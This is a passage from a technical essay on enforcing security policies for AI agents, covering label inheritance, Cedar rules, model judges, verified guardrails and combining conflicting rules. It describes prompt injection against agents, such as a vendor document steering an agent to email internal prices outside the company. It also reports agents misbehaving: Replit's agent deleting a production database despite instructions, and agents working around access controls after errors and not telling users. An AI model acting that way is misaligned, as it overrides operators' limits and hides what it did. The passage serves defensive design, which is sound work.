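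This resembles a join, but it can be less strict than intersecting the readers. Suppose one label, with priority 5, lets Ana and Ben read a document, and another, with priority 6, lets Ben and Carla read it. A report that draws on a document of each kind inherits the second label, so Carla can read material from a document she isn't allowed to open. Intersecting the readers would let only Ben read the report. A single ranking cannot represent two labels that restrict different groups, so an administrator who has such labels may need a third for combined material.

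An inherited label replaces a lower-priority label on an existing document, even one a person chose by hand, but it never replaces a higher-priority one. If Copilot cannot apply the inherited label, for example because the destination is read-only, it does not add the text. Users can later change an inherited label, and they can remove it if the company does not require labels.

Inheritance also depends on Copilot recognising the label. A label on a team or site does not pass to the items inside it, so Copilot can summarise chat messages from a "Confidential" team without showing that label. Copilot Chat does not recognise labels on data from connected outside services. In both cases, content marked as sensitive reaches the model as if it had no label.

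A correct label only helps if the software acts on it. John reports that in February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged a code error that had let Copilot Chat summarise emails marked confidential. The emails were in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, and companies had policies to block such summaries. Shrivastava (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users*, relays Microsoft's assurance that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. The harm was limited because the access check still worked when the label check failed. However, a company may want to keep a confidential draft out of AI summaries even when the person asking wrote it.

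### Labelling by origin and screening by content

Operators can also run classifiers on documents and tool responses to look for hidden instructions. This screening doesn't require a record of where a text came from, so it is fairly easy to add to an existing agent. It can also catch clumsy attacks in sources the operator trusts.

Screening misses attacks that look like ordinary text, such as the calendar invitation that misled Gemini or a false bank account number. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that defences that scan data for instructions have failed against adaptive attackers, who change their wording until it passes.

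False alarms are a problem too. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. If 10 documents in 10,000 contain an attack, the detector flags about 10 attacks and 100 harmless documents. About ten in every eleven alarms are false, and staff may stop taking them seriously.

An origin label does not depend on wording, so an attacker cannot remove it by rephrasing the text. But the label is wrong whenever the recorded origin is wrong or incomplete. If Ben copies a passage from the vendor's document into an internal page, the software may label the passage as trusted company text. Someone who takes over Ben's account can directly write text that the software labels as trusted.

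Labels also cannot separate a dangerous document from the many harmless ones that come from outside. The simplest response is to exclude all outside documents. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a preview setting, off by default, that stops Copilot from using external or untrusted emails as source material. If the vendor had emailed its document to Ana, this setting could have prevented the attack, but also the summary she wanted.

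Letting the agent read outside content while restricting what that content can influence is less drastic, but the agent still completes fewer tasks. Girrens and Wang tested their system on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents that use tools. With label checks on, the attack they tested never succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. They attribute the drop mainly to legitimate tasks that need outside data for an action requiring higher integrity, such as paying an invoice. These figures come from one design with strict rules, and the drop may be smaller in other designs.

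An operator can use both methods if it lets the classifier add restrictions but never remove them. The classifier could hold back a suspicious document, or limit who can read a file that turns out to contain salaries. If it finds nothing wrong with the vendor's document, the document should stay untrusted. That way, if the classifier misses an attack, the agent is no less protected than it would be without the classifier.

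## Writing the rules and placing the checks

The label on Ana's summary records that an outside address may not receive it, but the label can't block an email by itself. Her company has to write a rule that uses the label and run that rule before the software sends the email.

Baracaldo proposes two questions for deciding how to enforce a requirement. One is whether the requirement is precise or fuzzy. The other is whether the enforcement is deterministic, meaning that ordinary code gives the same answer every time, or statistical, meaning that the answer depends on a model's judgement. Four of her examples fit on the resulting grid like this:

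| | Deterministic enforcement | Statistical enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Precise requirement | Code removes Social Security numbers from outgoing text; access control refuses changes to a production database | A prompt asks the model not to change a production database |
| Fuzzy requirement | None, unless someone first rewrites part of the requirement precisely | A classifier blocks hateful speech; an adjustment to the running model reduces flattery |

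Some requirements suit both kinds of enforcement. For example, a company can back up its classifier for hateful speech with a list of forbidden words. The list is precise and easy to enforce, but it covers only part of what the company means by hateful speech.

The production database appears twice because a company can protect it in either way. In Baracaldo's example, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, the live one that a business runs on, after clear instructions not to make any changes. Relying on instructions here is the worst pairing on the grid because it gives up an available guarantee. Checking whether a command deletes a database takes no judgement, so an access rule on the agent's account would have blocked the deletion regardless of the model's output.

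Baracaldo calls this use of a prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement. People easily mistake such a prompt for a control because anyone can quickly write one for any requirement, and the model will often comply. She does not object to using the same prompt as guidance, since it may help the agent choose a suitable plan.

The guidance can fail even without an attacker. Baracaldo cites a study by Jha and colleagues in which agents ran into simulated errors, such as a missing file. In 64.7% of those runs, the agent then did something dangerous, such as working around access controls, and in over half of these failures it never told the user. She also cites FragFuse, a study of an attack that broke a forbidden instruction into fragments and mixed them with harmless text in the agent's long-term memory. The attack defeated access rules written into the prompts of four agents. It also defeated three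 separate guard systems that relied on language models, so having a second model make the decision does not amount to access control.

Deterministic enforcement also helps anyone who investigates afterwards. Kaptein and colleagues argue that identical inputs must always produce the same policy result, because otherwise an auditor cannot reproduce a decision from the log. A reproducible decision can still be wrong, since code also applies badly drafted rules consistently.

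### One requirement written three ways

Suppose Ana's company requires that no price data be sent to outside addresses. The quickest way to express this requirement is a sentence in the operator's instructions: "Never send price data to an address outside the company." The model can apply this to prices in any wording or language. But the instruction doesn't guarantee compliance, because the model decides whether to follow it and may have been misled by the vendor's document.

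The company could instead write the rule in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules developed by Amazon's cloud division, AWS. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway that sits between the agent and its tools and checks each call against the company's rules before the tool runs. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a model cannot affect the outside world directly because other software has to carry out its tool calls, so AWS treats the model as an untrusted actor and puts the control between the model and its tools.

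A Cedar rule has an effect (permit or forbid), a scope (who is acting, which action and on what resource) and usually a condition. This illustrative rule follows the pattern of AWS's examples about refunds:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"EmailTool__send_email",
  resource
)
unless {
  context.input.recipient like "*@company.example"
};
```

The rule forbids any email unless the recipient's address ends in the company's domain, but it does not permit the remaining emails. Cedar denies every action that no permit rule covers, so the company also needs a permit rule before the agent can send any email. A matching forbid rule overrides any permit, so emails to other addresses stay blocked.

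At step 7, the gateway would refuse the email regardless of how the model had reasoned or what the vendor's document contained. But this guarantee covers a different requirement from the one the company adopted. The rule doesn't mention prices, so it also blocks a harmless note thanking the vendor. AWS describes standard Cedar policies as stateless, meaning that their decisions depend only on the current request, and the request doesn't show that the text came from the price file.

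The company could not rely on an argument in the email tool where the agent declares whether the message contains prices, because the model fills in the arguments and could send prices while declaring that there are none. AWS contrasts arguments with facts about the user's identity, which come from a login token that the model cannot alter. The recipient's address is also an argument, but a rule can safely depend on it because the tool will send the email to that address.

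If the tool accepts several recipients in one piece of text, an outside address followed by Ana's would match the pattern above. The company should make the tool accept one address per call, or have the rule check each address separately.

To make the rule cover the price file again, the company could use Dogwood, a newer open-source language that builds on Cedar. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, Dogwood rules can depend on earlier events in a session, so a rule could forbid outside email once the file-reading tool has returned the price file. However, InfoQ (2026) reports that such conditions rule out the automated analysis AWS offers for Cedar, which is why AWS built a separate language. Any valid Cedar rule also works in Dogwood, so the company would not need to rewrite its existing rules.

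The company can also leave the rule in plain English and have a separate model check each call. Google Cloud offers this as "semantic governance policies". The company might write, "Do not send internal price data to addresses outside the company." When the agent's model proposes a tool call, a gateway intercepts it and sends it to a policy engine, along with the rule, the user's prompt, the conversation history and the list of tools. A language model in the engine checks whether the call complies with the rule and, by default, whether it matches what the user wanted. If the call fails either check, the engine replaces it with a denial message and a reason that the agent can pass on.

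This version stays closest to the company's stated requirement. The judge could allow the note thanking the vendor but stop one that reveals a price in words. It might also stop step 7 on the second ground alone, because Ana asked for an email only to herself.

Each of these verdicts comes from a model and can be wrong, and Google's overview gives no error rate. The judge also reads the conversation history. If that includes the vendor's document, the attacker's text reaches the judge as well as the agent. Google presents the feature as a defence against this kind of manipulation, so an operator should test it on documents written to mislead the judge.

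Google also suggests semantic rules for strict dollar limits, such as refusing automated refunds above $75. On Baracaldo's grid, this is a precise requirement enforced statistically, though one line of code could compare the refund to the limit with certainty. Google doesn't expect semantic rules to replace access control, and Google Cloud lets administrators apply both to an agent's traffic. Ana's company could use a fixed rule to decide which addresses the agent can reach and a semantic rule to judge the messages sent to them.

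### Turning written policy into rules

Companies usually write their policies for people, in documents that mix requirements with explanations and examples. Someone has to find the requirements, express them in a form software can apply, and correct the result. Each step can lose part of the policy.

Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, tested whether language models could find the requirements. Their method picks out the sentences in an application's design documents that set security rules. It sorts the rules by whether they describe acceptable or unacceptable inputs or outputs, has a second model check each one, and attaches examples from the documents. They call the result a policy tree. Security engineers review a readable draft before anything goes into use.

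They tried this on two internal business applications and compared the results with policies that security engineers had written. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the engineers' rules for a human-resources application and 19.4% for a security-operations one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found only 2.8% of the rules for the second application, but every rule it extracted was correct.

These are old models, and current ones may miss far fewer rules. Omissions still matter for human review, because an engineer who reads a short list of correct rules sees nothing to correct and will notice the missing ones only by going back to the original documents.

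Kholkar and Ahuja put the reviewed rules into prompts for another model, which classified the application's inputs and outputs. GPT-4o was right 68% to 73% of the time, depending on the application and on whether it was judging inputs or outputs. Kholkar and Ahuja call this highly effective as a first line of defence, which seems generous when more than a quarter of the decisions were wrong. Overall accuracy also doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms.

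Translating a rule into a formal language allows stronger checks. AWS lets an administrator describe a rule in English, and a language model translates it into the formal language Cedar. Software first checks that the tools and parameters in the rule exist. It then converts the rule into a mathematical formula and searches for logical errors, such as a rule that allows everything or contains an impossible condition. In one of AWS's examples, a rule permits refunds only for customers whose tier is both Gold and Platinum, so it can never permit a refund.

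The same analysis can compare two versions of a policy. In an AWS example, a discount rule has an exception for limited-edition products, and an editor limits that exception to orders of more than 200 units. The analysis reports that the new version is more permissive, although the extra condition makes it look stricter. The new version allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition units, which the old one refused.

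A rule can pass all these checks and still be wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains an example, apparently by accident. The written requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the Cedar rule below it requires an amount of less than 500, so it blocks a refund of exactly $500. The rule is valid and free of contradictions, so someone has to compare it with the written requirement to find the mistake.

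Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, try to catch such misunderstandings earlier. From a request in plain English, a model writes a policy as a Python function, along with a set of formal constraints that the function must satisfy. VeriGuard then looks for ambiguities in the request and asks the user to resolve them, or chooses the likeliest reading if no user is available. It generates tests and revises the function until they pass. Finally, a program verifier tries to prove the statement

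{*C*<sub>pre</sub>} *p* {*C*<sub>post</sub>}

This means that if the conditions *C*<sub>pre</sub> hold before the policy function *p* runs, the function will finish and the conditions *C*<sub>post</sub> will then hold. For Ana's company, *C*<sub>post</sub> could require that the function never approves sending a message with price data to an outside recipient. If the proof fails, the verifier's error message goes back to the model for another attempt.

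On a benchmark of four types of attack, VeriGuard reduced the average success rate of attacks on an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash from 51.9% to zero. The agent completed 63.3% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 42.1% when it was under attack without a defence. A simpler guardrail, which used a language model to check whether each action complied with the policy, also reduced the success rate to zero, but the agent completed only 40.2% of its tasks. The pattern was the same with three other models, so VeriGuard's advantage over the simpler guardrail was that the agent completed more tasks.

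This advantage may not have come from the formal proof. With VeriGuard's policies, task success was 38.1% when the software blocked each offending action, and 63.3% when it stopped just the offending tool call, told the agent which policy it had broken and asked for a new plan. The attack success rate had already reached zero before the researchers added formal verification, so this benchmark could not show any further protection from the proof.

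VeriGuard also relies on a language model at run time to extract the values that the policy function needs from the agent's text. If the model mistakes an outside address for an internal one, the verified function will apply the rule to the wrong address, even though the function itself works correctly.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) takes more of the process away from the model. The system checks tool calls against policies written in Lean, a language for both programs and mathematical proofs. It takes its facts from the company's own database and a record of earlier events, so it ignores any claim in a tool response that the customer has agreed. If data that a rule needs is missing, LeanGuard refuses the call.

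The researchers proved that LeanGuard allows a tool call only if it satisfies the formal policy, but the proof cannot establish that the formal policy matches the written one. They based the formal policy on the policies of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecom company, and formalised only the part that software can enforce at the tools. A model drafted the rules, and people reviewed and corrected them. The final set has 45 rules for 43 tools. Two of the rules are stricter than the policies they came from.

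On these tasks, agents using five of Alibaba's Qwen models made at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids, but made no such calls with LeanGuard. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when LeanGuard blocked calls without explanation. When it also identified the failed rule, task success was 70.9%, and the remaining drop could be due to chance.

A language model judged the runs against the full written policy and flagged 9.7% of those without LeanGuard and 6.5% of those with LeanGuard and its explanations. Some of the remaining flags were the judge's own mistakes, and others concerned requirements that nobody had formalised. The 6.5% figure is too rough to measure how much of the policy the formal rules missed, but it shows that a run can follow every formal rule and still breach the written policy.

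Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard on DTap, a collection of simulated attacks. The attacks' success rate fell from 57.9% to 5.9% for direct prompt injection and from 22.3% to 3.8% for indirect injection. The agents also completed fewer ordinary tasks, down from 53.1% to 12.5%, largely because the researchers had given them no permission to change any data. In the telecom tasks, which rarely require changing data, the completion rate for ordinary tasks stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct injection fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. A company whose agent has to change records would need to grant more permissions, and could expect less protection than in the overall results.

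### Policies for a single task

A permanent rule has to suit every task an agent may receive. Ana's company cannot forbid its agent from reading the price file, because some employees will need prices. But Ana's current request doesn't require them. Some systems therefore generate a narrower policy for each task.

In Conseca, one of these systems, a language model writes a policy for the situation at hand and deterministic code then enforces it, according to Baracaldo. For Ana's request, the policy might allow the agent to read the vendor's document and send one email to Ana. The code would then block the agent from opening the price file at step 5, two steps before the attempted email.

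If the model writes the policy from Ana's request and other trusted text before the agent opens the vendor's document, the hidden instruction cannot influence the rules. A model that reads the document first might add permission for the email the attacker wants.

Some tasks make it hard to write the policy first. If Ana asks the agent to follow a checklist for registering a new vendor, the actions it needs to take are listed in the checklist. The company can grant broad permissions at the start or extend the policy after the model has read the checklist, but neither is as safe as a policy fixed in advance.

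The policy's quality also depends on the model that wrote it. Baracaldo notes that Conseca enforces its policies deterministically but does not generate them that way, so the same request could lead to different permissions on different days. *ActPlane* (2026), which proposes enforcing agents' policies in the operating system, requires that a policy written by an agent not weaken constraints from a higher authority. Under this requirement, a mistaken policy for Ana's task might stop the agent from finishing, but it couldn't override the company's permanent rule about outside addresses.

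Progent also aims to follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs. Sankar and colleagues describe its policies as symbolic constraints on tool calls. Ordinary code can check such constraints, so they depend on a model's judgement only if a model writes them.

### Where to put the checks

Security engineers usually separate making a policy decision from carrying it out. An enforcement point intercepts an action and holds it while it queries a decision point, which applies the relevant rules and returns a verdict. The enforcement point then releases or blocks the action. In Google's system, the gateway is the enforcement point and the policy engine is the decision point. Palumbo and colleagues use a similar separation in FORGE, which holds each proposed action until its policy engine returns a verdict.

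Baracaldo recommends this arrangement for agents because a company can change its rules without changing the agent. She also suggests that one enforcement point could use several kinds of check, such as an access rule and a classifier. AWS adds that security checks scattered through the code of many tools are hard to audit. If the rules would always block a tool, a central gateway can also remove it from the list given to the model.

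A check governs only the actions that pass through it. Complete mediation requires every relevant action to do so. LeanGuard's guarantee holds only if every tool call with consequences goes through the monitor and the monitor receives accurate facts.

Operators can place checks at four stages of a run, and each gives them different information:

| Place | What the check can inspect | What it cannot do |
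|---|---|---|
| Incoming content, before the first model call | The text, its source and the user's identity | Tell which actions the agent will attempt later |
| Proposed tool call | The tool, its arguments, the user's identity and any record of earlier steps | Tell from the call alone where the text in it came from |
| Tool response, before the model reads it | The returned data and the call that produced it | Undo anything the tool has already done |
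| Final output | The reply to the user | Undo any action the agent took before replying |

In Ana's run, the vendor's document arrives in a tool response at step 4. The software can then attach the untrusted label, screen the text for instructions or withhold parts of it. The last chance to stop the email is at step 7, when the software can check the proposed call. A check on the final output would examine only the summary for Ana, after the prices had left the company.

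The check on proposed calls is therefore the most important for preventing harmful actions, but it often needs information from the other checks. For the email, it needs the labels that the software attached when the two files came in.

*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham et al., 2026) describes a more elaborate layout in CUGA, an IBM agent with five checkpoints. One blocks forbidden requests before the agent starts planning. Two add instructions to the system prompt and the tool descriptions. Another pauses risky tool calls until a person approves them, and the last filters or formats the final answer. There is no checkpoint where tool responses enter the prompt. If CUGA handled Ana's request, the vendor's hidden instruction would reach the model unchecked, and the system would have to catch its effects later.

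CUGA's policies raised the agent's success rate on 27 insurance tasks from 75% to 100% with OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, and results with two other models also improved. These gains are evidence that good instructions at the right moment are useful, but they provide little evidence about security because the tests measured task completion, not resistance to attack. By Baracaldo's test, the two checkpoints that add instructions are guidance, since the model can ignore them.

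Checks on tool calls also don't cover harm in the reply itself. In DTap's customer-service and travel tasks, attacks that aimed to do harm through the text of the reply succeeded in 30.2% of runs with LeanGuard and 41.0% without it. Ana could receive a misleading summary even if the agent never made a forbidden call. A check on the final output would have to rely partly on a model's judgement to decide whether the summary is misleading, but ordinary code can check exactly whether any bank account number in it matches the company's own record for that vendor.

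## Combining rules that apply to the same action

More than one rule may match a tool call. Suppose the purchasing department at Ana's company has a rule with priority 100 that allows the agent to email approved vendors. The data team has a rule with priority 50 that denies any email that sends price data outside the company. At step 7, the agent tries to send the internal prices to an approved vendor. Neither rule contains a mistake, but the first allows the call and the second denies it. The outcome depends on the combining rule, which turns the verdicts of all the matching rules into one decision.

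### Five combining rules

| Combining rule | How it decides | Effect on the price email |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | One denial blocks the action, whatever other rules allow | Blocks it |
| Permit-overrides | One permission allows the action, whatever other rules deny | Allows it |
| First match | The first matching rule in the list decides | Depends on which rule comes first |
| Highest priority | The matching rule with the highest number decides | Allows it |
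| Most specific | The matching rule with the narrowest scope decides | Depends on the scope of each rule |

A rule's scope is a poor guide to its importance. If the most specific rule decides, the email goes out when purchasing permits it for this one agent and the data team forbids it for the whole company. Swapping the two scopes would stop the email, although the leak would do the same damage in either case.

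Priority numbers can mislead too. The two departments chose 100 and 50 separately, so the numbers don't show that anyone weighed the convenience of vendor email against keeping prices secret.

Permit-overrides can work for a company that denies everything by default and then lists exceptions. But one carelessly broad permission cancels every denial it overlaps with.

### What existing systems do

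Cedar uses deny-overrides, so it would block the email.

Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification from the company's Agent Governance Toolkit team, leads to the opposite result unless the operator changes a setting. Software that follows the draft must support four strategies: deny-overrides, allow-overrides, priority and specificity. Priority is the default, so the engine sorts the rules from highest to lowest priority and applies the first match. It would allow the email under the permission at 100 and never evaluate the denial at 50. The draft describes deny-overrides as the safest strategy and notes that the priority default preserves compatibility with earlier behaviour.

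Microsoft's engine also allows an action by default when no rule matches, which makes missing information dangerous. Suppose the data team's rule tests a field that records whether the email contains price data. If no software filled in that field, the engine treats the condition as false, so the denial doesn't match and the default may let the email through. If an unexpected error occurs during evaluation, however, the engine must deny the action.

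A company can connect Cedar to Microsoft's engine as an outside evaluator, but the engine calls Cedar only when none of the engine's own rules match. Purchasing's permission would match first, so Cedar's forbid rule would never run. The company would lose deny-overrides even though no one had edited a Cedar rule.

*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common policy layer for all of a company's agents, and the paper supports both answers. Its formal model compares priority first, then effect (deny beats approve, which beats allow), then specificity and finally the version of the policy. Under this order, the permission at 100 wins and the email goes out. The later description of the policy language leaves priority out of conflict resolution, so a denial beats a permission whenever both match, and the email is stopped. The paper presents conflict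 resolution in UPA as deterministic, and either version would be, but two engineers could follow the paper faithfully and build one system that sends this email and another that stops it.

An operator can find out how a product handles conflicting rules by giving it a permission and a denial for the same harmless action. It helps to test the rules both in one file and in separate files, because the results may differ. Microsoft's draft, for example, describes first-match evaluation for a list of rules but offers the four strategies for competing policies.

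### An algebra of policies

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) defines how policies combine precisely enough to prove theorems about it. Tether checks what a coding agent's commands would do before letting them take effect. A policy in Tether is a function Π that takes the current state *S* and a proposed action *a* and returns allow or deny.

Policies form an order by permissiveness. Π<sub>1</sub> ⊑ Π<sub>2</sub> means that whenever Π<sub>1</sub> allows an action, Π<sub>2</sub> allows it too. The policy that always denies is at the bottom of this order and the policy that always allows is at the top. (For labels, ⊑ pointed towards the more restrictive label. For policies it points towards the more permissive policy.)

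Two policies can then combine in two ways:

- Their meet, Π<sub>1</sub> ⊓ Π<sub>2</sub>, allows an action only if both policies allow it.
- Their join, Π<sub>1</sub> ⊔ Π<sub>2</sub>, allows an action if at least one of them allows it.

Let *E* be purchasing's email policy and *D* the data team's policy. For the price email, *E* returns allow and *D* returns deny, so their meet, *E* ⊓ *D*, denies the email and their join, *E* ⊔ *D*, allows it. For policies that always return a verdict, the meet is the same as deny-overrides and the join is the same as permit-overrides.

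Tether collects the verdicts of all the local rules that match an action. If any verdict is deny, the result is deny. If every verdict is allow, the result is allow. If no rule matches, the policy's default applies.

A policy can also include other policies, marked "require" or "grant". A required policy combines with the local result by a meet, so it has to allow the action as well. A granted policy combines by a join, but only with the default, so it has an effect only when no local rule matches:

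| Local rules | Required policies | Granted policies | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one denies | Any verdict | Any verdict | Deny |
| Any verdict | At least one denies | Any verdict | Deny |
| At least one allows and none denies | All allow | Any verdict | Allow |
| None matches | All allow | At least one allows | Allow |
| None matches | All allow | None allows | The default |

If Ana's company makes *D* a required policy, purchasing cannot authorize the release of the prices. Adding *D* as a granted policy would not stop purchasing from doing so, because a grant can only loosen the default.

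A Tether rule allows a matching action if the rule's condition holds and denies it otherwise. A rule that allows email to vendors would therefore deny the summary the agent has to send Ana. Adding another rule that allows email to staff would not help, because the vendor rule would still deny email to Ana, and the staff rule would deny email to every vendor. The policy author has to name both groups in one condition.

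### What the proofs guarantee

Sistla and colleagues used Lean to prove four properties of these definitions:

- If a local rule denies an action, no additional local rule can reverse the denial.
- If a required policy denies an action, no local rule, default or granted policy can reverse the denial.
- The order in which an author lists rules and policies makes no difference.
- A denied action leaves the recorded security state unchanged, so a failed attempt cannot alter a label or raise the agent's privileges.

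The first property holds because new rules can add verdicts to the collection but cannot remove any, so a denial stays in it. New rules can still loosen a policy. If no rule matches an action and the default is deny, adding a rule that permits the action allows it.

These guarantees matter most when several departments edit the rules. The data team can confirm that its denial works without reading purchasing's current rules or any it adds later.

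Under a priority scheme, the data team can't be sure its denials will hold. Someone can add a permission with a higher priority, such as 200, and reverse a denial that worked the day before. To prevent this, the data team would have to review every new rule with a higher number than its own. The order of rules can also matter, because a tie between two rules with the same number may be broken by their position in the file. A priority scheme can still give the same answer every time, and a denied action need not change the security state.

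In its draft, Microsoft tries to restore part of what is lost when priority decides between rules. Companies can place policy files in nested folders, and a rule in a lower folder can replace a rule of the same name from a higher one unless the higher rule is a denial. Microsoft calls this ban on replacing denials a security invariant.

The invariant stops a team from replacing a denial, but the draft's merging steps leave two ways around the denial. A permission with a different name joins the merged list, and if it has a higher priority, the engine reaches it before the denial. A policy in a lower folder can also declare that it does not inherit, which removes all the policies above it, including any denials.

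Deny-overrides has its own drawback, because any exception has to be written into the rule that denies the action. If a contract requires the company to send one vendor its prices, purchasing can't allow this by adding a permission, and the data team has to amend its rule. This is slower, but it means the people responsible for the prices agree to the exception.

The proofs cover only how Tether combines verdicts. If the data team's condition doesn't detect prices written out in words, the combined policy won't detect them either.

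### Outcomes between allow and deny

The same method works with more than two outcomes if they can be ranked on a single scale. In *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Pathak and Jain (2026) rank four outcomes from mildest to strictest: allow, flag, quarantine and deny. Their system, GAAT, evaluates all the policies and takes the strictest result. They prove that the order of evaluation doesn't affect the result and that adding a policy never weakens enforcement.

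GAAT's rule for combining confidences is less convincing. Each policy also returns a confidence between 0 and 1, and the combined result takes the highest, even if it came from a policy with a different outcome. If one policy denies an action with confidence 0.5 and another allows it with confidence 0.99, GAAT reports a denial with confidence 0.99. Anyone reading the log would need to check the separate verdicts to see that the confidence in the denial was only 0.5.

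Some outcomes can't be ranked by strictness. Suppose one policy requires a manager to approve an email and another requires the software to remove phone numbers from it. Neither requirement includes the other, so applying only one would drop something the company wanted. Raghav and colleagues let a verdict carry obligations, which are further steps such as redaction or logging. UPA collects the obligations from every matching rule, so the manager's approval and the redaction can both apply to the same email.

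### Restrictions from the user and the destination

Rules about one action can also come from different parties. *Guardian Agent Flow* (Yang, Lihinikaduarachchi et al., 2026) combines what a user has said about her information with the receiving website's stated data practices.

Suppose Ana asks the agent to submit a billing question through a vendor's web form, "without my phone number". GuardianAgentFlow holds the outgoing request. A language model reads relevant passages from the site's privacy policy and proposes one of three actions: allow the request, transform it by removing some details, or deny it. A separate model call looks for restrictions in Ana's instruction, without seeing the site's policy, and returns the words that support each one. Ordinary code checks that the quotation is genuine and then takes the stricter of the two results:

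*d* = *b*<sub>site</sub> ∨ *b*<sub>user</sub>, where allow ⪯ transform ⪯ deny

Ana's instruction gives "transform", so the system removes her number even if the site's policy is reassuring. If she had written "do not send this request", the result would be "deny" whatever the site's policy contained. The system may also remove details that Ana never mentioned if the policy lets the site sell contact details.

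When the result is "transform", the system adds the details Ana wants left out to the list of information to protect and removes them from the list of information the task requires. Her restriction therefore takes precedence even if the model had listed her number as necessary for the form. One model call then rewrites the request and another checks the new version against the same lists, for up to three rounds. If the checks still fail, the system does not send the request.

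Yang and colleagues tested this on 579 constructed requests, paired with the public policies of 30 web domains. A request counted as a success if the system took the right action, removed the private text and kept the phrases the task needed. GuardianAgentFlow succeeded on 96.5% of requests. When the system still extracted the user's restriction but left it out of the final decision, success fell to 93.6%. A single model call that did the whole job succeeded on 88.5%, so the strict combination explains only part of the system's advantage.

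The guarantee that code cannot loosen a restriction applies only once the model has extracted that restriction correctly. If the model misses what Ana said about her phone number, the code has no restriction from her to combine with the other rules.

Taking the strictest result also gives every contributor a veto. This is acceptable for Ana, who has authority over her own request, but not for a web page, which has no such authority. GuardianAgentFlow largely avoids the problem by treating the site's policy as evidence of how the site handles data and using its own model to decide what follows. Before combining restrictions, an operator should decide which sources may contribute them.

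### Duties that a denial cannot satisfy

Baracaldo's conflict between a ban on email and a duty to alert an emergency contact about a risk of self-harm is harder to settle than the price email. Deny-overrides satisfies the ban by blocking the message, but this breaks the duty. In the algebra of policies, the strictest policy is the one that always denies, and it fails every duty even though it satisfies every prohibition.

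A combining rule only chooses between verdicts on an action the agent has proposed. An agent can also breach a duty by proposing nothing, and then the enforcement point has no tool call to hold. The software needs a separate check for whether an emergency has arisen and whether the message went out in time. Security researchers call such duties obligations, and Baracaldo notes that they often come with a deadline.

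Some of these conflicts are only apparent, because the agent can fulfil the duty without sending an email, for example by phoning the contact or alerting a member of staff. Before deployment, a company can list each duty and confirm that at least one permitted action would fulfil it. Baracaldo cites earlier research on the related problem of finding obligations that a program cannot complete because it lacks the necessary privileges.

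If email is the only channel, the company could decide in advance which rule takes precedence. It might write an exception for the duty into the ban. Hospitals already do something similar for emergency access to patient records. Deciding in advance gives people time to take advice, and the software then applies the same order every time.

But someone has to foresee the conflict, and attackers could exploit the exception. A document could contain an invented threat of self-harm and list the attacker's address as an "emergency contact". The company could limit the damage by allowing only a fixed message to a contact the user registered earlier. Even with a fixed order of precedence, the result is uncertain because it depends on a model's judgement of whether the user is at risk.

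A system can also pass the conflict to a person. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) sorts constraints into three classes. Hard constraints permit no violations, soft constraints permit them with a stated penalty, and escalation constraints transfer control to a human. When an escalation constraint applies, SARC suspends the action and waits for the person's decision. The time limit depends on how long the action remains reversible. If no decision arrives in time, SARC denies the action.

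That default suits a payment, because the company can usually pay an invoice the next day. In the emergency, however, nobody alerts the contact if the ruling is late. A company that uses escalation for duties should therefore choose a timeout outcome for each duty. Sending the emergency message may be safer than denying it, though this again fixes the precedence in advance for cases where no one responds. Escalation also needs staff who are available at night and can judge the case quickly.

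A designer might instead give each rule a penalty and let the agent minimise the expected total. Besanson shows why this fails for a rule that must never be broken. Suppose a risky action brings a gain of *G* with probability 1 − ε and breaks the rule with probability ε, at a penalty of *M*. A safe action brings nothing. An agent that maximises its expected score takes the risk whenever

(1 − ε)*G* − ε*M* > 0, which is the same as ε < *G* / (*G* + *M*)

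With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 1,000, the agent accepts any chance of a breach below about 0.1%. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero. If the company knew ε, the actual chance of a breach, it could set a penalty high enough to deter the agent, but it will rarely know ε that precisely. Penalties do let the agent choose which rule to break in the emergency, when it has to break one. But the same finite penalty also applies on ordinary days, when the agent could trade away the email ban for a small gain.

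Most of the systems Baracaldo surveyed choose a policy by text similarity rather than by any of these methods. Typically, a model converts the user's request and each policy into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. The software then applies the policy closest to the request. This needs no formal language, so it can handle rules that exist only as prose, and it is a reasonable way to find policies that might be relevant.

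Similarity is a weak way to settle conflicts because it measures what a text is about, not how much a rule matters. Suppose a distressed user writes, "Don't email my sister, she'd only worry." The sentence is close in wording to the email ban, so the software may select the ban in the situation the duty exists for. If another user in the same danger phrased it differently, the software could select the duty instead. An attacker can also word a request to resemble whichever policy suits them.

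A narrow exception agreed in advance is the best of these options for conflicts that a company can foresee. Escalation is a sensible fallback for other conflicts, as long as someone has decided what happens if nobody responds to the escalation.

### The cost of stacking statistical checks

Deny-overrides has little downside when every rule is exact, but it has a serious drawback when the verdicts come from classifiers or other models that sometimes block harmless actions, because a single false alarm stops the agent.

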